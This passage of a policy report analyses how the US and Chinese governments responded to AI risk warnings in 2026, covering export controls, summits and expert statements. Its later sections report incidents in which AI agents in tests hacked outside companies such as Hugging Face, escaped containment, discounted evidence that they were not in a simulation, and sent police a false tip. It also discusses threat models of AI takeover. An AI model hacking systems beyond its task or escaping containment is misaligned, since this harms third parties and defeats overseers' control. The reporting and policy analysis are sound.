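| Task force's call for incident reports, October | Oversight | Unclear | No |
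| FTC investigation, confirmed in October | Oversight | Yes, as demands for information | No |
| Deadlines for auditors and safety teams, December 3 | Oversight | No | No |

None of the measures was a development restraint.

### A turn toward restraint, or a safer race?

The German Marshall Fund saw the June 2 order as a small but meaningful change because the White House had acknowledged that the government has a role in making AI secure. It attributed the change to both Mythos and the approaching midterm elections, since AI was unpopular and some Trump supporters wanted the government to vet new models. After the government partly lifted the export controls, Semafor went further and described the beginnings of a system in which the government controls the release of frontier models.

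The shutdown of Fable 5 supports this view better than anything Trump signed. The administration had just refused to authorize compulsory licensing, yet three days after a major launch it imposed a license requirement on a company that investors valued at $965 billion. Officials who dislike regulation in principle may still act quickly and forcefully once something frightens them.

Other observers think the government was making the race safer without slowing it down. Mehta and Williams noted that Trump opened the June 2 order by praising America's refusal to stifle innovation. When the Commerce Department relaxed the export controls, its spokesman said the aim had been to keep America the global leader while protecting national security. Kessler told Congress that more regulation would not necessarily improve security.

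This second interpretation better explains why the official tests cover only hacking, why the export order concerned foreigners, and why the government lifted it soon after Anthropic blocked one jailbreak. The government has become much more willing to control who gets a powerful model and when, but it has not tried to control how powerful the next one will be.

However, that is partly because of the kind of warning the government received. Restricting access is a sensible response to a model that is good at hacking, but not to runaway AI research, which officials have not yet had to respond to. Their record since April is therefore only weak evidence that they would refuse to slow development if they became convinced an intelligence explosion was under way.

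In May Trump canceled the signing of even a voluntary order because he thought it might endanger the American lead. In June his officials accepted a large loss for one company, but they could assume its competitors would keep America ahead. A limit on AI research automation would have to apply to all the leading companies, so officials would not have that reassurance.

Controlling releases could also make an intelligence explosion harder to see. Under the June 2 order, the government's early access begins up to 30 days before a developer plans to share a model with other partners. By then the model may have been helping its developer with research for months. If companies wait longer to share their strongest models because they expect trouble over releasing them, the government may have less warning of what those models can do.

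## What China's leaders have signalled

Xi Jinping's speeches and his government's plans and budgets for AI point in somewhat different directions. Xi has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control, while his government has spent heavily to make China self-sufficient in it. American officials often talk as if China's intentions were already clear. Vice President Vance doubted that the United States could pause AI because China might not pause too.

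### What Xi has said

In April 2025 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party. He told them that China had to become self-reliant in AI, above all in advanced chips and basic software, and that the state should mobilize the whole country's resources to achieve this. He also said that AI brought risks that people had rarely faced, and he called for new laws, monitoring, early warning systems and emergency plans. These remarks are better evidence of concern about safety than a speech to foreigners would be, because Xi had little need to impress the Politburo with such concern. However, state media published a summary that foreigners could read.

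Three months later, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai, three days after the White House had published its own plan. China's plan called for international cooperation on testing AI for risks and for shared safety standards. It also called for more data centers and wider use of AI, and it set no limit on how capable AI could become. Li proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, probably based in Shanghai. Gizmodo pointed out that the proposal came in a tense year, after Washington had tightened controls on chip exports. The plan was partly a bid for influence among countries that felt left out by American companies and policy.

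The word "controllable" in Chinese policy documents can mislead foreign readers, because it often describes technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. Xi's 2026 remarks to Trump about "human control" are harder to read as being about foreign supply.

### Plans to use AI everywhere

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, told ministries and provinces in its "AI Plus" guidelines to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. It set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, adopted that October, the Communist Party again called for AI Plus, and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies. It also promised stronger governance of AI.

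Chinese officials can mostly meet their AI adoption targets with existing models, so a pause in training stronger ones would disrupt China's plans less than it would disrupt American companies, whose investors are paying for the next model. But the same plans would help China in a race, because they fund power, chips, robots and trained engineers.

### Money and chips

The largest sums of state money have gone to chips. In 2024 the government set up the third phase of its national semiconductor fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) to invest over many years. A national fund for AI companies followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Private companies spend more on data centers. Alibaba alone promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years.

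Five American companies had committed more than $650 billion to AI infrastructure for 2026, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. Comparisons with Chinese spending are rough, because labor and construction are cheaper in China and local governments add subsidies that are hard to count. But none of the announced Chinese funds resembles the $200 billion crash program that RAND's players had to respond to. A secret program is possible, but one that large would need enormous numbers of chips, and China is short of them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told PolitiFact in January 2026 that there was "a really big difference" between the two countries in the quality and quantity of the chips they could make.

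### Does Beijing want superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks China and the United States have very different goals. China's official plans support both views.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, however, argue that the Chinese state is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) partly by routes that American companies neglect, such as AI modeled on the brain or trained through robots and city services. If they are right, looking only for giant language models would underestimate the effort. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to a kind of AI whose Chinese name can mean either AGI or merely "general-purpose AI." Chinese companies have been clearer about their goals. DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as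 the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the ultimate aim was superintelligence.

An ambitious country would also look modest if it lacked chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who wants stricter export controls, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly said that limited access to advanced chips is the main constraint on their ambitions. If that is right, we can't infer from China's slower pace how fast its leaders want to go.

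China has been slow to take up an offer of better American chips. In May 2026 Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in all. None had shipped by the end of that month's summit. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still saw few Chinese orders, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that expected the next two years to decide everything would probably have wanted every chip it could get. The American conditions, which included outside inspection of each shipment and a promise not to use the chips for military purposes, may have put buyers off. But the weak demand looks more like part of a long-term effort to become independent in chips than a rush to develop AI.

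All this suggests that the Chinese state wants AI to be widely used and wants its own supply chain, while China's leading AI companies want AGI and the state has not told them to stop. That could change quickly, because Chinese leaders made these plans when they did not believe an intelligence explosion was under way in California.

### "Virtually no controls"

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, a reporter asked Trump about new rules for AI. Trump said his administration was "looking at controls" but did not want the United States to fall behind, and added that "China has virtually no controls" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*).

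Chinese law already restricts AI companies. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the government, and hundreds of services have done so. The rules also govern training data and ban political content that the Party considers harmful. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the internet regulator has penalized the video app Jianying and the image generator Jimeng for breaking that rule. The US federal government has no comparable licensing system for chatbots.

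Chinese officials' 2024 AI safety framework also mentions the danger that an AI could act on its own and compete with humans for control, and the 2025 version added principles for preventing this, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). A third version, from September 2026, covers AI agents and open-source models. That month, Anthropic researchers' warnings that AI might escape control drew attention in China, where policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

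Trump's claim comes much closer to the truth if it refers to the building of more capable AI.

| Chinese measure | Legally binding? | What it covers | Does it limit AI research inside a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on generative AI, 2023 | Yes | Services offered to the public | No, they exempt internal use |
| Labeling rules, 2025 | Yes | AI-generated content | No |
| Safety frameworks, 2024 and 2025 | No | Many risks, including loss of control | No |
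| Rules for AI agents, in preparation in 2026 | Unclear | Users' authority over what agents do | Apparently not |
| State-led safety benchmark, begun in 2026 | Not yet | Data leaks and false answers, among other things | No |

The exemption for internal use matters most here, because the 2023 rules would not apply to a Chinese company that automated its whole research department without offering the result to the public. The benchmark is a partial exception to the focus on content. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes it as part of Beijing's effort to improve oversight of the models themselves, but the concerns it addresses have little to do with runaway AI research.

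None of the US measures of 2026 limited automated research either. But China's censors check what a model says before the public can use it, while American officials have mostly worried about what hackers could do with it.

China's leaders could also do more than the written rules suggest. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant from selling shares two days before what would have been the largest stock offering in history. If Party leaders became frightened of an AI project, they could probably halt it within days, without a court order or a new law. They could use the same power to speed the project up.

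### Three summits in 2026

The US and Chinese governments had tried to discuss AI before, at talks in Geneva in 2024. Singer (2026) recounts in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Biden administration brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought diplomats who wanted an end to export controls. The talks achieved little. Singer thought 2026 offered a better chance because China was investing more in safety. The Shanghai AI Lab, for example, had built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's.

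Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. On the flight home he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" and had "talked about possibly working together." He did not explain what the guardrails were, and the two governments signed nothing on AI. Officials said privately that they were considering regular talks. A center at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more positive, saying the meeting had helped make dialogue on AI more pragmatic.

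Before Xi and Trump held talks in Washington on September 24, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is," which suggested that he would resist new limits. Xi said publicly that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control." According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

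*Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives China's account of the private meeting. Xi said that the two countries competed in AI but had even more reason to cooperate, and that they should combine their strengths "rather than guarding against each other." The last phrase was probably also a complaint about export controls. In the Chinese account, Trump replied that AI bears on the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it.

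Both governments announced the results of the Trump-Xi summit on September 26. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the same two things but called the subject artificial intelligence. Neither announcement defined an incident. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments," according to Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026).

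Some analysts thought even these steps were useful. The two sides had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that such working-level arrangements could make stability more durable (carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

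Within about a week of the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He instead announced the voluntary Accord with six American companies. If Xinhua reported his private remarks accurately, he had endorsed closer cooperation with Xi only days earlier. The dialogue survived, but a Chinese official would have had good reason to question its purpose.

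On November 16 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Three days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, during a gathering of Asian and Pacific governments. In his speech there, Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

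Accounts of Trump and Xi's private meeting differ more than those from September. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" and says Trump described a discussion of superintelligence that didn't get as far as defining it. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, but Voice of America did not find that agreement in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither agreement, only Xi's call for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

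China will make a commitment on AI in writing when it wants to. In November 2024, the Chinese and US governments both published Xi's agreement with Biden that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nothing published in 2026 goes further. The two governments have not written down what the guardrails are, which incidents they will report, or any limit on training or automated research. Xi and Trump were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

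### Telling a sincere signal from a tactical one

China would give up little if the United States accepted Xi's calls for control. A slowdown restricts the leading country more than those behind it, so a trailing country has a reason to propose one whether or not it fears AI. In 1946, for example, the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs and proposed that every country ban them and that the United States destroy its stock, while Soviet scientists worked on a bomb.

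Xi may be worried about AI as well as behind in developing it. The Communist Party has spent decades making sure that no company, army or movement can challenge it, and it has no obvious reason to let an AI do so. Mixed motives would still be enough for a deal, provided Xi would remain worried if China caught up.

Steps that require China to give something up would be better evidence of its intentions. In Geneva its diplomats wanted export controls lifted, and a government that offers to cooperate on safety only in return for chips is at least partly after the chips. Singer thinks Washington should refuse any such trade. China would be more convincing if it offered to discuss extreme risks with the controls still in place, or if it sent a delegation of engineers to the talks.

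Restraint at home would be even stronger evidence. Beijing could close the exemption for internal use and require its companies to report how much of their research AI is doing. It could also stop them from publishing the weights of their most capable models. Once anyone can download a model, no government can recall it, so a leadership that seriously feared loss of control would be uneasy about open release. Open models have helped Chinese companies win users worldwide despite their shortage of chips, so giving them up would hurt those companies. So far Beijing has favored open models, partly because it distrusts closed American ones such as Mythos, though the latest framework suggests some concern about the risks of open models.

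Chinese officials also have reason to distrust American calls for guardrails. Bessent said in November that American laboratories' lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. The American government is also tightening chip controls, so its calls for guardrails may look to a Chinese official like an attempt to make that lead permanent.

### If China drew level

The payoffs from the earlier worked example show how China's position could change if it catches up. Suppose again that a state values winning at 100, losing at 0 and loss of control at −200, and that both sides will race if there is no deal. If the state sees only a 2% risk of losing control and has a 20% chance of winning, racing is worth 15.6 to it, so it should accept any deal worth more than that. If it catches up and has a 50% chance of winning, racing is worth 45, so a deal has to be worth almost three times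 as much.

If the state instead believes that the risk of losing control is 30%, racing scores −46 when it is behind and −25 when it is level. Both are worse than losing the race, so it should want a deal in either position. In this example, a state that fears AI would still want a deal after catching up, but one that only wants to slow the leader might not. While China is behind, its leaders would give the same speeches with either motive.

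China could catch up with the United States through better domestic chips, stolen models or a slowdown in American progress. Its leaders would then hear the same argument that American officials hear now, that they should not stop while they might win. Companies such as Alibaba would have more to lose from a pause, and the Party might start to see AI as a way to settle old disputes, including the one over Taiwan.

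Parity could also make the United States more willing to bargain. The first treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up and neither side could expect to pull safely ahead. Trump has refused joint safety work while believing that the United States leads "by a lot." An American president who no longer believed that might accept Xi's offer, if it still stood.

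## How disputed expert warnings allow governments to wait

Between September 2025 and November 2026, scientists, former heads of state and people building frontier models repeatedly warned governments about AI that could improve itself or escape human control. Neither the US nor the Chinese government responded by limiting automated AI research. Officials seldom had to reject a warning outright, because someone with good credentials was usually already disputing it.

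### Who issued the warnings

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, campaigners published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, and to enforce the agreement. They eventually included 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computing's highest honor), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and prominent Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and predicted that American opposition would keep the call from achieving much.

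A month later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right.

The companies then began to issue warnings themselves. In Anthropic's June 2026 post on AI that builds its successors, Jack Clark and a co-author asked for the option of slowing down. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Clark thought some models might be able to improve themselves within two years. Anthropic also expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so, which Lawfare found striking from a market leader.

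In July, more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear weapons experts and AI company researchers, met at the Vatican and issued the Rome Declaration. They wanted to prevent fully automated self-improvement "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems" (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*).

Less than two weeks later, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier." More than 1,300 eventually signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that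 many signers did not want a pause.

By September, some people in the AI industry wanted to slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." Four days later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed and asked the government to help with international coordination.

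In November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at a public lecture in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high, according to Forbes Australia. Axios then reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' strongest internal models were safe to release. Some insiders thought training should stop.

| Warning | Did the warners want a slowdown at once? | What Washington did next |
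|---|---|---|
| Red lines, September 2025 | No | Went on opposing global rules, but agreed to a dialogue with China a year later |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Yes, a ban on superintelligence | Launched the Genesis Mission, then challenged state AI laws |
| Anthropic's post, June 2026 | No, they wanted the option | Cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models over a jailbreak |
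| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | No, they wanted a way to halt AI | Set no limit on automated research |
| "Pacing the Frontier," July 2026 | No, they wanted the tools | Discussed voluntary tests of hacking ability with companies |
| Coxon, Amodei and Altman, September 2026 | Yes | Trump called the danger a hoax, then signed the voluntary Accord |
| Christiano and company employees, November 2026 | Some of them | Agreed dates for auditors and safety teams |

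The steps in the last column came after the warnings, but the warnings did not necessarily cause them. Some steps went against the warnings. By early September, about six weeks after the companies' employees asked for an international effort to pace AI, the United States had secured a G20 agreement on light regulation, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

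### Reasons to doubt an explosion

Some of the disagreement is about the science. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that predictions of runaway self-improvement rest on implausible assumptions about growth. He stresses the diminishing returns and bottlenecks that Chan and colleagues think self-improvement could overcome.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a newer argument, that greater intelligence helps a researcher choose what to test but does not make the tests any faster. In Luuk's model, an AI with intelligence β, between 0 and 1, picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

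β + (1 − β)r

If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an AI with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the cleverer AI is less than five times as fast. It can never be more than nine times as fast, however rare productive hypotheses are, because 0.9 is nine times 0.1. In simulations where a physical experiment took 100 times as long as a digital one, even an AI that chose hypotheses perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish with physical experiments, compared with 9.4 with digital ones.

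This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could invent new weapons or medicines overnight. It is a much weaker reason to doubt an intelligence explosion in software, because AI research happens mostly on computers, and Luuk accepts that purely digital work could go much faster. The model also follows a single agent, whereas Chan and colleagues worry about millions of agents working at once.

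Luuk concludes that governments should restrict what AI systems can do and know, more than how intelligent they are. An official who accepted this would rather restrict access to AI systems than restrain their development, which is roughly what Washington has chosen.

Measurements have not resolved the dispute either. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, report that as of August 2026, an independent benchmark from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup in AI capabilities, although Anthropic's own data suggested one. Three months later, METR's calculation from OpenAI's pretraining loss pointed to a large acceleration.

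Experts who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen can still expect serious harm from AI. Semafor describes an MIT survey in which 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe before 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. The survey counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so an expert could give such an answer without expecting an explosion.

### Accusations of bad faith

Other critics question the motives of the people giving the warnings. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by $1 billion. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced much of the funding for hundreds of groups to a few donors in the effective altruism movement. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement,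 replied that the groups were more fragmented than Sacks suggested, and that some rich people believing in a risk doesn't make it less real.

The funding probably helps explain why these views get so much attention, but it explains much less about "Pacing the Frontier," whose signers build AI for a living.

On September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX" and part of a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them (Associated Press report in ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). But the executives' willingness to call for such regulation is at least as good evidence that they are sincere as that they are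 conspiring.

Many critics suspect that AI companies expect to profit from being regulated. A commentator for The Daily Wire argued that Anthropic was falling behind OpenAI and wanted rules that would eliminate its competitors, and that its talk of danger made its product look powerful. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed to go public days before its June post. Amodei has replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that disadvantage frontier companies, according to Fortune (2026).

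Trump's complaint and The Daily Wire's are hard to reconcile, because the same rules cannot both ruin the leading companies and entrench them. But a leading company could gain if every developer stopped at once, because it would keep its lead. An official therefore has some reason to be suspicious of such a company's warnings, although this potential gain doesn't show whether the technical claim is true.

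### Choosing which experts to believe

When experts disagree, a president can listen to the ones who recommend what the president already wants. Fortune (2026) reports that in May Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg joined Sacks in phoning Trump to oppose the planned order on AI and cybersecurity, and Trump called off the signing. Musk and Zuckerberg were both developing advanced models. On the day of the "hoax" posts, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an interview, and the two agreed that people were too alarmed about AI. Huang knows the technology well, but a slowdown would also reduce his company's chip sales.

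Trump had political reasons to prefer Huang's opinion. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) suggests that AI offers Trump a race America is winning, a booming stock market and an expert class to defy. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that about 40% of the stock market depended on optimism about AI in July. Shares slipped after Amodei's essay.

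The record supports this explanation better than any of the others, but the number of experts offering reassurance can fall. By September the Associated Press was listing Musk with Amodei and Altman among the leaders who wanted more government oversight. Two weeks after the "hoax" posts, the administration signed its Accord with these leaders' companies and three others. Trump may have wanted the companies' cooperation more than he feared their predictions, but he could no longer cite an industry united against oversight.

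### Warning while building

People who say a technology might kill everyone but keep building it invite the charge that they don't mean it. A critic quoted by Willison (2026) argued that if Anthropic really wanted to slow AI self-improvement, it could stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it, but it did the reverse. The critic did not favor a slowdown and only wanted to point out the inconsistency.

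Anthropic argues that pausing alone would only change who leads. The argument is coherent, but to accept it, the public must trust a company that has chosen the profitable course. The AI Daily Brief similarly complained that in "Pacing the Frontier," an industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself.

Warnings from people with nothing to sell have done no better, which suggests that apparent hypocrisy is not the main obstacle. The academics and religious leaders who signed the 2025 statements had little effect on American policy. Coxon gave up his job and reportedly his Anthropic shares, but The Daily Wire still suspected a publicity stunt because he had been at the company for only a few months. By one count, 22 governors and members of Congress answered his post with calls for regulation, but 19 of them were Democrats, and a warning that one party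 adopts is easy for the other to dismiss, even when the person who gave it is sincere.

### Alarms that come to nothing

A false alarm makes officials less likely to believe the next one. Trump used this argument twice in September. He compared warnings about AI to those about climate change, which he also calls a hoax, and a week later he dismissed the people warning about AI as the same ones who had predicted everyone's death before (Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026)).

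Scientists have been largely right about climate change, so it is a strange example of a false alarm. Officials evidently count warnings they disbelieved as false alarms, even if the warnings were right. The main predictions about AI have not failed either, because their deadlines have not passed. Amodei's is in September 2027, Clark's in 2028 and Christiano's in late 2029.

The problem will get worse as these dates pass. If nobody's agents have taken over the internet by next September, critics will say Amodei was wrong, even if better security prevented a takeover. The biologists who paused their work on recombinant DNA faced similar criticism when the accidents they feared did not happen. Vague predictions would be safer for the warners' reputations but give officials even less reason to act.

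### Waiting for proof

Conclusive evidence of an intelligence explosion might be the explosion itself. Ojha argues in *The Capitalist's Conscience* that by the time everyone agrees that AI can improve itself without people, the institutions meant to govern it will already be out of date. Amodei made a related point in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing governments to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

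No government has yet had to face this problem in full, so the record offers only a partial test. METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, and none of Washington's measures set any consequence for crossing it. But an official who acted on every plausible early sign would sometimes stop useful research unnecessarily.

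Fist and Khan try to avoid the dilemma by separating preparation from the decision to slow down. They want the government to require more openness about automated research, hire people who understand it, develop verification technology and set thresholds in advance. These steps would be useful even if the danger proved small. They also warn that if a government waits until the public panics, it may choose a crude policy, such as a ban on data centers.

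Their list also includes extending the American lead over China, to give the United States more time to manage the danger. A reader objected that this would mean continuing to speed up the research they want to be able to slow.

### When officials acted anyway

Fable 5 went offline in June, the day after Amazon warned the White House about a jailbreak, although experts disputed that warning too. More than 30 people from industry and universities signed a letter against the restriction (Kelley, 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*). Sacks, the leading critic of AI alarmism, defended the government's decision.

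Governments can therefore act on a warning that experts dispute. Amazon's warning concerned a specific flaw that testers could check within days, the Commerce Department already had the power to act, and only one company would lose much. A warning about self-improving AI has none of these advantages. Matthew Meselson's advice on biological weapons had some of them in 1969, because the president could renounce the weapons on his own authority and would give up little.

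Warnings have also influenced American states, where lawmakers of both parties have kept regulating AI despite Trump's opposition. In early September, the chief sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety went further than anyone in the administration. They wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But they asked AI companies to arrange it among themselves, five weeks after employees of those companies had asked the federal government for help. Companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, and a contributor to Lawfare argued in March that fear of this already discourages them from cooperating on safety.

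## Whether incidents move governments more than measurements do

Officials who dismiss predictions of runaway AI may find it harder to dismiss an AI system that has already done damage. Many people who want a slowdown therefore expect one to follow an accident. In 2026 governments saw several accidents, all fairly small, and some striking measurements of AI progress.

### How a disaster changes policy

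The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis that draws officials' attention to a problem. He thought statistics about a problem, or "indicators," often fail to do this on their own. Thomas Birkland made the idea more precise in *After Disaster* by studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, and it either does harm or reveals that harm is possible. The harm is concentrated on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much effect they will have.

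Incidents can attract enormous attention without leading to action. School shootings in the United States rarely change the law, whereas the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act a year later. The spill's harm was plain, everyone knew whose ship had caused it, and lawmakers had been arguing over proposals for years. A ready proposal matters because public interest fades, especially once people see what a solution would cost. A series of incidents also tends to achieve more than a single one.

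Governments may respond quickly to an incident without restricting the activity that caused it. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, they had agreed on two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the staff to draft them. Neither convention limited the building of reactors.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

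The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 fits most of Birkland's definition. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents stuck on difficult tasks in a hacking test went looking for answers in other companies' systems. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to Mitchell.

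The harm was modest. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and OpenAI's customers were unaffected. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world because no human had told the agents to attack anyone.

Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the incident by July 23. When asked about it a few days later, Trump talked about looking at controls without letting the United States fall behind. He brought up China in his answer, although the accident was entirely American.

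On September 10 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI. He gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behavior (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) adds that Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill that week to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules.

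Only Sanders's bill would have slowed AI down, and he announced it seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Voluntary testing was the most readily available policy when the incident happened, because Trump's June order had already set an August 1 deadline for a framework for testing models before release.

Hawley's investigation came two days after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that the senator used recent warnings of existential risk to support the inquiry. The break-in probably made those warnings easier to believe, and they gave Hawley a reason to treat it as more than one company's security failure. It is therefore hard to say how much effect the break-in would have had without the warnings.

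### Companies paused and governments asked questions

OpenAI did slow down. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of the month, and the company said the work on security had delayed its research at significant cost. It later disclosed that it had also paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

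Other companies had similar accidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found three cases where its models had broken into outside systems during tests, and by September it had disclosed a fourth. The models had assumed, or been told, that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that they were not. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

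In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government sites. In one case in July, a small Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay in telling them "unacceptable," according to Fortune. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

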